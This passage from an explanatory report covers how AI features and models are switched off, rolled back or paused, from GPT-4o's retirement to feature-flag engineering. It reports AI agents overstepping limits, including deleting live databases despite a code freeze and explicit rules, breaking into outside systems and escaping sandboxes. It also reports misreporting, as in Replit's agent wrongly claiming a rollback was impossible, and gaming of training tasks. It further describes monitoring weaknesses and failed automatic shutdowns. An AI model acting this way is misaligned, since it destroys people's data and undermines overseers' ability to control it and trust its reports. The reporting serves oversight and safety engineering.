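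Character.AI, another companion service, tried a gradual withdrawal in autumn 2025. After legal pressure following the suicide of a 14-year-old user, it announced in October that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. Some of them were still very distressed. A few weeks' wait is also hard to justify if a chatbot is failing to detect that a child is in danger. The company should then restrict those conversations immediately, even if it keeps the rest of the service running for longer. OpenAI's practice of moving sensitive conversations to another model was a reasonable attempt at this, and probably worth the complaints it caused.

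### What notice, export and continued access can repair

Advance notice seems to soften the loss of a model or companion app, but not prevent it. Notice gives people time to test another model on their work, save what they want and say goodbye. Users of the companion app Soulmate knew beforehand that it would shut down, but the researcher Jaime Banks, who surveyed them at the time, still described "deep grief" to Scientific American.

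Users also need to believe that a removal is final. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of companion users' online communities, found that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to fix it, while people who chose to end the relationship themselves showed more closure. OpenAI had reversed its first removal of GPT-4o, in August 2025, within a day or so, so users had good reason to expect that protest would work again in February 2026. Restoring the model was probably still right, because users had had no time to prepare, but it made the final retirement harder to accept.

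An export of old conversations preserves a record and may help someone recreate a character on another service, as some Soulmate users tried to do. Saved prompts and examples may be most of what a person needs for work, but they are less useful to someone like Rui's owner. OpenAI kept users' GPT-4o conversations, but anyone who continued one got a reply from a newer model. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) proposes that people recognise a companion partly by its usual behaviour and partly by their shared history with it. If this untested theory is right, a transcript saves the history but loses much of the behaviour. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum summary of the *"Death" of a Chatbot* research, describes people using archived chats to try to restore the old personality, so an export might prolong some users' attempts to get it back.

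Continued access is the fullest remedy, because the user keeps the model. It also places the largest burden on the company, which has to run and maintain an old model and remains responsible for what it does. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that these larger customers can turn on selected older models for a limited time while they adapt. Individuals have less bargaining power, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) found few expectations or requirements that companies help them through such a change.

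After February 2026 people could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface for developers, but this was a poor substitute for ChatGPT. They needed other software to chat with the model, and they might not get the same version. On February 17, four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the version that had been updated to match the one in ChatGPT. Wu found in August 2026 that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, before the updates that many of the protesters had got to know.

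## AI agents: databases deleted in seconds, and OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

OpenAI could give GPT-4o's users two weeks' notice because the harm it worried about built up over months of conversation. An agent with access to a live database can do damage before anyone has read what it is doing. Coding agents deleted one live database in July 2025 and another in April 2026. In both cases, switching the agent off immediately afterwards would not have restored any records.

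In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI stopped training some of its most advanced models for about two weeks, and did so again in September. Anthropic also paused some training. The companies' products stayed available, so the people who lost access were mostly their own researchers.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

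Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from requests in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an app. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and repeated it several times. The agent still deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrote that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

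The false statement about the rollback could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. An owner who believed it might have spent days rebuilding the records by hand, or overwritten the copy that still existed. Lemkin was relying on the agent for information about damage it had caused, which is a good reason to check the backups directly.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, but the company did not withdraw the agent. It began separating the development database, where the agent works, from the production database that an app's customers use. It also promised to make restoring from backups simpler and to add a planning mode in which the agent can discuss code without changing it. The separation probably matters most, because an agent that can't reach the production database can ignore a code freeze without harming customers.

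### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting the storage volume that held the company's database. The deletion took nine seconds, as Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*.

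During a 30-hour outage over a weekend, rental companies couldn't see their customer records or bookings. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, wrote that the last three months of reservations were gone, but PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, said the agent had used an access token with full permissions, the same kind of stored credential that attackers took from Drift. The agent used the token to call an old command that deleted data immediately, whereas Railway's newer deletion commands had a delay. Railway restored the data and added the delay to the old command.

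When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive actions without permission. This "confession", which got a lot of press attention, is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards and it can sound convincing whether or not it is accurate. It is more useful to know that the rule already existed. Like Lemkin's freeze, Cursor's safety rule was an instruction that an agent could read and then fail to follow.

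### Permissions and backups in place of an off switch

Microsoft's test for AI incidents is whether a team can contain one within 60 minutes, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Faster staff would not have been enough, because even someone watching the screen would have had to notice the command, understand it and find the stop button in that time. PocketOS could still have removed Cursor afterwards to prevent a second deletion, but it needed a different safeguard to prevent the first.

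Permissions limit in advance what an agent can do. A company can give the agent a token that reads the database but can't delete it, or a copy of the data to practise on. It can also require a person's approval for a short list of destructive commands. Unlike a rule in the agent's instructions, a permission works even if the model misreads the situation, because the database server rejects the command.

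Requiring approval makes agents less useful, since people adopt them to avoid approving every step. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day, its user will probably start clicking yes without reading. A request to delete a production database should be rare enough for the user to take it seriously, so requiring approval for a short list of commands is likely to work better than requiring it for a long one.

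When permissions fail, backups and delayed deletion turn a permanent loss into an outage, but only if the agent can't delete the backups with the same token. A backup also restores only the data that existed when it was made. If a rental company backs up its bookings every night and an agent deletes them at 5 pm, the company loses that day's bookings unless it can reconstruct them from emails and payments. Backups can't recall a confidential file that an agent has posted online, so protection against leaks and break-ins has to come almost entirely from permissions.

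### Amazon's review of AI-assisted changes

An outage at Amazon shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent or its permissions caused the problem. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had deleted and recreated part of a cloud system in December 2025, which led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon called this user error, because an engineer's account had wider permissions than it should have. It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region of mainland China. It still introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

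In March the newspaper reported that Amazon had called engineers together to review a series of outages on its shopping site, and that a briefing note had listed AI-assisted changes among the causes. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague to approve such changes. Amazon disputed the emphasis on AI, saying that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that none had involved code written by AI.

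Amazon was defending its own product, but its argument about permissions is reasonable. A person with the same account could have deleted the same system. However, an agent may delete and rebuild something that an engineer would have repaired, and it can do so before a colleague can object. Whichever explanation is right, the remedy was to restrict access and add a reviewer, which Amazon could do without switching off its coding tools.

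### OpenAI's first pause

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI staff failed to notice for weeks that agents were misbehaving, and shut them down only after they broke into Hugging Face. The company then stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and decided case by case which other work could resume.

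OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, announced that the company had taken the larger step of stopping reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Many tasks in this stage involve running code or using tools, so a model can affect other computers long before its release.

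Apart from containment, another reason to stop training was that it might have been rewarding the agents' behaviour, in which case continuing it unchanged could have made the next model worse. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic traced part of the problem to training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Redwood Research, a safety organisation that OpenAI brought in, likewise described the agents as seeking high scores rather than pursuing a long-term scheme.

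OpenAI said it also slowed down because Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the break-in, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level while it worked out safeguards. On August 7, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the release would wait for more testing and security. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

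The table separates OpenAI's restrictions, because the "two-week pause" was only one of them.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the break-in | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet-connected tools | A separate safety decision on each workload |
| Two weeks, before August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | None published in advance; OpenAI used the time to strengthen security and extend monitoring |
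| Still on hold on August 18 | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | More evidence from smaller runs that the model behaves well and the safeguards work |
| From about August 7 | Work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | A move to better isolated systems |
| Announced September 25, ended October 1 | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | A confirmed repair and further attempts to break the system |

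### What kept running, and what the pause cost

ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products stayed on sale in August, and smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Some work on Astra met the new standard and went ahead. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first, which was sensible because it needed that research to decide when the rest could restart.

Customers kept the models they already had, so OpenAI didn't need a fallback for them and mainly gave up time on future products. It said the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate leaves out staff time, the two idle weeks and any revenue lost by releasing Astra later.

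Monitoring is a continuing cost. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company might be tempted to cut back on monitoring as memories of the break-in fade.

The new monitoring still depended partly on how quickly people reacted. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and if they couldn't, they had to pause the activity. An agent could therefore act for about an hour before staff had to pause it. That may be fast enough to interrupt a long attempt to escape a test system, but not to prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

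### The second pause, in September

OpenAI announced another training pause on Friday, September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, an agent found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The commission said no non-public information had been accessed.

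OpenAI's own report attributes the pause to an incident during training, not to the government incidents. On September 20, a research model in training reached an outside chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline with a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Other training presumably depended on the same assumption, which would explain why OpenAI paused much more than that one run.

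The manual shutdown also came late. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, about two hours longer than the rule OpenAI had announced in August would have allowed. It isn't clear whether the person who acknowledged the alert thought the automatic shutdown had worked, didn't have the authority to stop the run or was still investigating.

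OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause on tool use stopped staff from using those models as agents in their own work, which probably slowed projects unrelated to the faulty run. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, says that ChatGPT and the public service for outside developers were unaffected.

According to the same report, training had already penalised this kind of escape. OpenAI decided to abandon the affected run and start a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. It lost whatever progress the old run had made, which is harder to accept than a delay. It said it would restart other work only after verifying that it had closed the gap and testing the system further.

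A few days later OpenAI also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI could have made this decision without the pause, because it concerned release rather than training.

### How training resumed

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, six days after announcing the pause, but didn't say so publicly until October 23. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found flaws that OpenAI then fixed. They also found one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers have since released corrected versions, so the pause slightly benefited people with no connection to OpenAI.

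The tests showed that the earlier repairs hadn't been enough. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had removed many connections between its training systems and the internet but kept a few for measurements, logs and identity checks. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says the agents found weaknesses in nearly all of these. OpenAI had already tested its systems during the August pause, so either that testing was too limited or the later testing agents were better at finding flaws.

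OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and plans to continue until it thinks its safeguards are good enough. Replit similarly decided to keep its agent away from production databases. Both companies let the agent keep working but removed its access to the place where it had done harm. The drawback for OpenAI is that its models get less practice on the live web, where pages change and websites fail in ways that a stored copy may not reproduce.

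The company doesn't appear to have said whether its largest planned run, which was on hold in August, has started. "Resumed training" may not mean a full return to its earlier plans.

### Anthropic's pause

Around the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan reports that the pause followed two incidents disclosed in late July. In one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model had continued to treat its environment as a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been too prone to take harmful actions to complete its task.

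Anthropic later cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also built a monitor that blocks anything resembling an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. In principle, this suits a fast agent better than giving staff 30 minutes to investigate, although OpenAI's experience in September shows that an automatic stop can also fail. A false alarm would end a legitimate task, but an interrupted training exercise is usually easy to repeat.

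北京商报 describes moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work as part of the response to the incidents. Nolan says the transfers began in April, which suggests Anthropic started strengthening its security before it disclosed the July incidents.

The timing of Anthropic's pause is more puzzling. On August 14 Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If its own pause began soon after the July incidents, it was still under way or had only recently ended. The statement is consistent with the pause if Anthropic had paused to put those safeguards in place. But someone comparing the two companies that week would have concluded that only OpenAI had paused.

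### Whether the pauses show that a laboratory can stop

The pauses are good evidence that a leading AI company can stop expensive work when it wants to. Forlini reports that August was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. It did so while preparing to sell shares to the public and competing closely with Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote on X that the pause was a positive sign and could guide how companies handle such concerns. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also thought OpenAI was making a real effort. He added that more of its researchers would have left without a pause, so the company may have given up less by stopping than it seemed.

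The pauses also came after the harm. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The employee who posts as "roon" welcomed the August and September announcements but wanted the next pause to come before any loss of control. Astra is a partial exception. It was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI slowed work on it because of what it might be able to do. But the company did so only a few weeks after another model's actions had shown what such abilities could lead to.

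Both companies also decided for themselves when to stop and when they had done enough to continue. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework during the August pause. Revising it was reasonable, since much of the document dated from 2023, when these dangers were mostly hypothetical. But a company that can change the conditions during a pause can also make them easier to meet. In February, Anthropic had already softened an earlier commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

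Outsiders could check very little of this. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) noted that when OpenAI announced the two-week pause, it didn't answer a question about when the slowdown had begun. OpenAI discloses misbehaving models under a framework it describes as voluntary. The public learned of the October restart three weeks late. If OpenAI had restarted on September 28 instead, few people outside the company could have known.

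In an independent pilot review earlier in 2026, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but Redwood and METR had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

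Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who criticised the flattering update, called the slowdowns "a good first step" and asked for predictable pauses that outsiders can verify. OpenAI and Anthropic could partly meet this request by publishing their conditions in advance and letting an evaluator confirm from computing records that the runs had stopped. Checking whether a model is safe enough to resume training would be much harder. Freedman expects the length of future pauses to depend partly on how hard that check is and on market pressure.

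## What makes an AI feature cheap or costly to remove

OpenAI's training pauses hardly affected its customers, but other switch-offs hurt users more or took much longer. The table lists the main cases roughly from fastest to slowest, measured from the launch, the fault or a prominent complaint.

| Case | Time to switch-off | What the operator cut | What stayed on | Fallback | Main loss | Did it return? |
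|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 2024 | Five days before planned release | The whole feature | The rest of Windows | Ordinary file search | A selling point for new computers | Yes, ten months late |
| Grok's replies, 2025 | About 16 hours from the faulty code change | The reply bot on X | X, and presumably Grok's app | Grok's app | Public answers on X | Yes, within four days |
| Tessa, 2023 | Under 24 hours from Sharon Maxwell's screenshots | The whole chatbot | NEDA's website | Written advice, other charities | A prevention course | No |
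| Google Earth images, 2026 | About 30 hours at most from launch | Image generation | Maps and real satellite pictures | Other image tools | Mostly embarrassment | Not so far |
| Instagram @-mentions, 2026 | 77 hours from launch | One function | Muse Image | Uploading photos by hand | Mostly embarrassment | No |
| ChatGPT's flattering update, 2025 | Four days from launch to the start of the rollback | One model version | ChatGPT | The March model | The update's improvements | Not in that form |
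| Replika's role-play, 2023 | Soon after a regulator's order | One function, worldwide | Ordinary conversation | None that many users accepted | Relationships and paid features | After seven weeks, for existing users |
| Drift, 2025 | 12 days from the first theft to the first disconnection, 28 to withdrawal | Connections, then the chatbot | Salesloft's main platform | Contact forms | Sales leads | After 11 days, probably without Salesforce |
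| Grok's image editing, 2026 | About 16 days to a block for all users | Sexualised edits of real people | Other image tools | None needed | Activity on the reply bot | Testers got past the block |
| Apple's news summaries, 2025 | Almost five weeks from the BBC's complaint | Summaries for news and entertainment apps | Other summaries | Publishers' headlines | A little convenience | After eight months |
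| OpenAI's research agents, 2026 | Weeks from the first misbehaviour | Some training and tool use | ChatGPT | Existing models | Research time | Yes, with tighter limits |
| MyCity, 2026 | 22 months from reporters' tests | The whole chatbot | City web pages and 311 | The same pages and 311 | Very little | No |
| Copilot's email fault, 2026 | Never; a fix began after about three weeks | Nothing | Everything | None needed | Control over labelled emails | Not applicable |
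| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025–26 | No single incident; retired six months after its first removal | One model | ChatGPT | Newer models | Companions and working routines | Once, for paying users |

### Whether dependency slows companies down

In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model once many other applications relied on it. Tay and Galactica were withdrawn before anyone had built much on either. The researchers expected the problem to get worse as models reached more users and more sensitive uses, because customers, shareholders and possibly regulators would object to a shutdown.

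Several later cases fit this pattern. Meta and Google took only days to remove tools that hardly anyone relied on. Microsoft left Copilot running in customers' offices while fixing the email fault. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in stages, and businesses and developers who had built on it kept access to it longer than people who only chatted with it.

Dependency doesn't explain other cases. Tessa had been on NEDA's website for 15 months and its use had just jumped, yet NEDA removed it within a day. New York kept MyCity for 22 months, although few people used it. xAI delayed acting on Grok's image editing, although the feature was brand new.

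The prediction fits these cases moderately well, but they can't prove it, because age, dependency and type of harm tend to vary together. The harm from the new image tools was visible in a screenshot, while GPT-4o's alleged harms built up over months of private conversation. OpenAI may have moved slowly because people depended on the model, or because the harm was harder to see. A better test would be an established, well-used feature that suddenly did something terrible in public. Grok's reply bot and Tessa come closest, and both were gone within a day. This suggests that visible harm may matter more than dependency, but two cases are too few to be sure. The list also leaves out any company that quietly withdrew a popular feature before reporters noticed.

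Even a company that wants to switch off an AI feature immediately may be unable to because of how it built the feature.

### How a feature flag works, and how it fails

Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, describes how software can check on each request whether a feature is on. For example, when a customer sends a message to a chatbot on a shop's website, a line of code checks whether the chatbot is on. A second piece of code looks up the current setting, perhaps in a database, and can take account of who the customer is. If the chatbot is on for that customer, the software calls the model; otherwise, it runs the fallback. Because the check happens on every request, an operator can change what the next customer gets by changing the setting.

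The shop should check the flag on its own server, just before it calls the model. Hodgson points out that a flag that only controls a button may leave the function behind it running at a web address that users don't know. That is fine for an unfinished feature but not for a harmful one, since anyone who has saved the address can keep using it. Behaviour built into a phone app is harder to change, as Apple found, and Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* warns that updating apps can take weeks.

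The service that stores the flags can also fail. OpenFeature's *Flag Evaluation API*, an open standard, requires software that can't retrieve a flag's value to use a default written in its code. LaunchDarkly, a company that runs flags for other businesses, had such a failure in July 2026. According to *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate* (2026), customers' software should have kept its last saved setting, or used the default if it had none. Some customers then had to restart their applications to receive changes again. During an outage in October 2025, some LaunchDarkly customers couldn't log in to change a flag for up to 12 hours.

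Suppose the shop turns off its chatbot because it is giving dangerous advice. The flag service then goes down, and one of the shop's servers restarts without a saved setting. If the default is "on", the chatbot comes back for every customer on that server. A default of "off" prevents this, but an outage at the flag service can then turn off a chatbot that is working properly. "Off" is probably still the better default for a shop whose staff can take over from the chatbot.

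A switch that has worked before can still fail in a new situation. In December 2025, Cloudflare used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool (Cloudflare, 2025). Its engineers followed their written procedure and had used the same system several times before, but never on the type of rule involved. The switch skipped the rule correctly, but a years-old bug caused later code to fail when it tried to read the rule's missing result. For around 25 minutes, the failure affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

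Software that displays a chatbot's answer could easily break when no answer arrives. Hodgson recommends testing each feature flag on and off. Ten flags have 1,024 possible combinations, but most flags don't affect each other, so a team can focus on the settings it expects to use and the fallback settings.

Cloudflare's switch did so much damage partly because the change reached its whole network within seconds. Cloudflare now introduces most such changes gradually and reverses them automatically if something breaks. An emergency stop for a harmful chatbot probably still has to take effect everywhere at once, because a gradual stop leaves some users exposed. That makes it more important to test the stop beforehand.

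A feature with a stop button still needs a cautious launch. In June 2025 a fault in new code crashed Google Cloud systems in every region. Cyber Security News reported that engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and deployed a "red button" to disable the code within 40. In its own account, quoted in benjamincongdon.me's *When Red Buttons Arent Enough* (2025), Google admitted that no feature flag protected the code. With a flag, Google could have turned the code on in a single region first and limited the crash to that region.

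### Keeping the model, prompt and search index together

Turning a chatbot off is simpler than making it behave as it did last month, because its behaviour comes from several parts. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes business systems that handle one question in separate steps, which run a safety check, work out what the user wants, rewrite the search, write the answer and format it. Each step has its own prompt, and a team has to test all of them again when the model changes.

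A model that is better overall can still do worse on particular cases. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) gave successive models the same prompts for judging search results. On one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1 but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly. A team that has rewritten its prompts for a new model should expect similar new errors if it restores the old model and keeps the new prompts.

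Restoring only the old prompt can also break other software. *Prompts Don't Roll Back Like Code* (2026), a post on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, gives the example of a new prompt that changes the format of a model's output. Engineers adapt another program to read the new format, and that program stops working when they restore the old prompt.

The old model may also be unavailable. Many developers call a model by a general name such as "gpt-4o", which the provider can redirect to a newer version. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) recommends a dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which always means the same version. A dated name makes rollback possible only while the provider keeps that version available, and *AI Assurance* says providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) therefore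 advises rerunning tests after every model update, including minor ones.

Chatbots that look up documents have one more part to preserve, the search index. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, which the index stores, and the software looks for documents whose numbers are close to those of the question. A different embedding model produces incompatible numbers. For one model family, *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) found no overlap between the top ten results of two versions. A team that has deleted its old index must therefore process every document again before it can go back to the old model.

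Indexing 138 million documents took more than ten hours on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. At the same rate, a shop with 50,000 short help articles would need less than a minute, so it has little need to keep an old index as long as it keeps the articles. DigitalOcean, which hosts AI agents, warns customers that they can't return to an earlier version of an agent if they have deleted its documents.

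Large operators have a harder choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a separate index for each embedding model, but *Drift-Adapter* (2025, unrelated to the Drift chatbot) notes that serving two at once can double the cost. Its alternative is to translate the new model's queries so that they work with the old index. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) cites a result in which this achieved 95–99% of the search quality of full reprocessing, but argues that reusing the old index only postpones the work. A team that may need to return to the old model could see the delay as an advantage, since it still has the old index.

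AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, adds an agent's tool permissions and decision limits to the list of things to save. It also recommends that teams label one complete version as known to be good. The most recent version may be only an hour old and have its own faults. Even the four-week-old model that OpenAI restored in April 2025 had faults.

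### Finding machines for the old model

An old model in storage can't answer anyone until the operator loads it onto machines. Suppose a service needs 100 machines and has 20 spare. The operator can load the old model onto those 20, move a fifth of the users across, and then reuse the 20 machines this frees. Moving everyone takes five rounds, so if each round takes 20 minutes, the rollback takes an hour and 40 minutes. With 100 spare machines it would take 20 minutes, but the operator would be paying every day for twice the machines it needs. A shortage of spare machines may be part of why OpenAI's rollback took a day.

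Restored systems are often slow at first. Many services avoid repeating work by saving recent results in a cache, which is empty when a system starts. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* recommends sending users back gradually while the cache fills. During its October 2025 outage, LaunchDarkly returned traffic to an old route with empty caches. Customers' software kept retrying, the extra requests overwhelmed the service, and about 99% of connections from customers' servers failed at the worst point. Language models have a similar weakness. tianpan.co's *Model Rollback Velocity* (2026) points out that changing the model makes saved work on repeated prompts unusable.

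A shop that rents its model from OpenAI or Anthropic can leave the machines to them.

### Separate switches for products that share a model

An operator that wants to switch off a model in one place and keep it running elsewhere, as xAI did with Grok's replies, needs a separate flag and prompt for each place, and separate credentials wherever the model can take actions. It also needs a single switch that turns the model off everywhere, in case the fault is in the model itself.

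Cloudflare applies the same idea to groups of customers. It runs independent copies of some services and changes the copy for free customers first, so a mistake should reach only some customers. This is sensible engineering, but it is a little uncomfortable when the mistake could hurt someone. An operator of a health chatbot would do better to start with volunteers who know they are testing it.

### What a flag can't reverse

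A flag stops an AI feature from doing anything new but doesn't undo what it has already done. If a faulty assistant has saved a note wrongly saying that a customer is entitled to free delivery, the restored version will read the note and keep promising free delivery until the operator finds and corrects it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends storing a version number and time with each piece of text in a search index. The same labels on notes, database entries and emails would let a team find everything the faulty version wrote. Without them, the team must check every record or restore a backup, which also erases good entries made since the backup.

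Credentials also remain valid after a feature is switched off, as Drift's customers discovered. They are much easier to revoke if the operator gives each AI feature its own credentials and keeps a list of the systems that accept them.

Nobody can reliably recall a published picture or a piece of advice, but the operator can warn the people who received it if it knows who they are. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers keep enough information about customers to contact those with safety-critical uses first in a shutdown. The same records would help an operator send these warnings. For example, a pharmacy that could identify the 40 people who asked its chatbot about doses could phone them all in an afternoon.

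People's habits change as well. tianpan.co's *Why Rolling Back an AI Feature Is Harder Than Rolling Back Code* (2026) says that some users were furious when a company withdrew a flattering update, because they had built their work around it. If this refers to OpenAI's April 2025 update, it is probably an exaggeration, since people had so little time to get used to that version. It fits GPT-4o's retirement much better. Inside the organisation, staff who no longer answer customers forget how, and managers stop replacing those who leave.

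### Practising the switch-off

*Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) describes a 2016 YouTube outage in which Google tried a risky way of reducing traffic and caused further failures. It recommends testing recovery methods before an emergency and saving the riskiest ones for the worst outages.

A fallback that nobody uses is especially dangerous. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes a failure in about 2001, when Amazon's shopping site showed delivery times from a cache and queried the main database if the cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and the flood of queries locked up the database. The whole site went down, and Amazon's warehouses around the world stopped too. AWS now avoids fallbacks where it can and uses the unavoidable ones as often as possible.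 For a chatbot, regular use means sending some customers to staff every day, so that the staff still have working logins and know the current rules.

The people who operate the switch need practice as well. Cloudflare's staff log in through Cloudflare's own products, so a large outage could lock them out of the tools they need to end it. The company set up emergency access to 18 important services and had more than 200 people practise using it on April 7, 2026. An AI company whose engineers use an agent to release software should make sure they can withdraw the agent without its help. AWS's guidance on agents suggests rehearsing a rollback every quarter and aiming to finish within five minutes.

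### One support chatbot, built two ways

An online shop might receive 2,000 support chats a day, 300 of them about refunds, and use a chatbot to write the replies and issue the refunds.

In the first design, the shop puts the chatbot's prompt in the website's code and calls the model by its general name. The chatbot uses the same payment credential as the checkout. After the launch, the shop cuts its support team from ten people to two and removes its phone number. One Saturday evening the provider updates the model, and the chatbot begins refunding orders that are years old.

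There is no flag to switch the chat off, so the manager has to find an engineer, who removes it from the website, tests the change and releases it. This takes three hours. Cancelling the payment credential would be quicker, but it would also stop the shop from selling anything. The engineer can't restore the old model because the model's general name now points to the new version. Once the chat is gone, customers have nobody to ask until Monday. By then there is a queue of thousands for two people who can each answer 60 chats a day. The payment records don't show which refunds came from the chatbot, so someone has to check every refund.

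In the second design, the shop uses a dated model and saves it with the prompt, the help articles and the refund rules as one version. One flag controls refunds and another controls the whole chatbot, and both default to "off". The chatbot has its own payment credential with a daily limit, and the shop holds each refund for two hours before paying it. The shop keeps all ten support staff. They handle a tenth of the chats every day and spend the rest of their time on emails and returned goods, work that can wait in an emergency.

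The provider's update no longer reaches the chatbot, but suppose a careless change to the prompt causes the same fault. The manager turns off the refund flag, and within a minute or so the chatbot starts passing refund requests to staff while answering other questions itself. If the flag doesn't work, the manager can cancel the chatbot's credential. Staff were already taking 200 chats a day, about 30 of them on refunds. The extra 270 bring the total to 470, which is within the 600 that ten people can manage. Staff also cancel the bad refunds that haven't been sent. An engineer restores the saved version within minutes and tests it before turning refunds back on.

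Switching off the whole chatbot would be harder. Staff could start taking chats just as quickly, but about 1,400 customers a day would have to leave a message and wait. The handover works well mainly because the shop can switch off the chatbot's refunds and leave the rest running.

The eight extra staff are by far the largest cost. At £30,000 each, they add £240,000 a year in salaries, although the shop also gets their other work. The technical work takes perhaps a few hours a month. Someone has to test the flags in both positions, run a drill every quarter, check a new model before the provider retires the old one, and delete flags the shop no longer needs. Hodgson cites the $460 million loss at Knight Capital, a trading firm, as a warning about managing flags badly. Customers with honest claims also wait two hours longer for their refunds.

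Almost any shop should be able to afford the flags, the separate credential and the saved version. The staffing is harder to justify. A small shop could keep five people, enough for the 300 refund chats but little else, and accept that a full switch-off would leave most customers waiting. A service like NEDA's would have much less room to economise on staff, because the people waiting might be ill.

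## Why organisations leave a failing feature on, and the rules that push the other way

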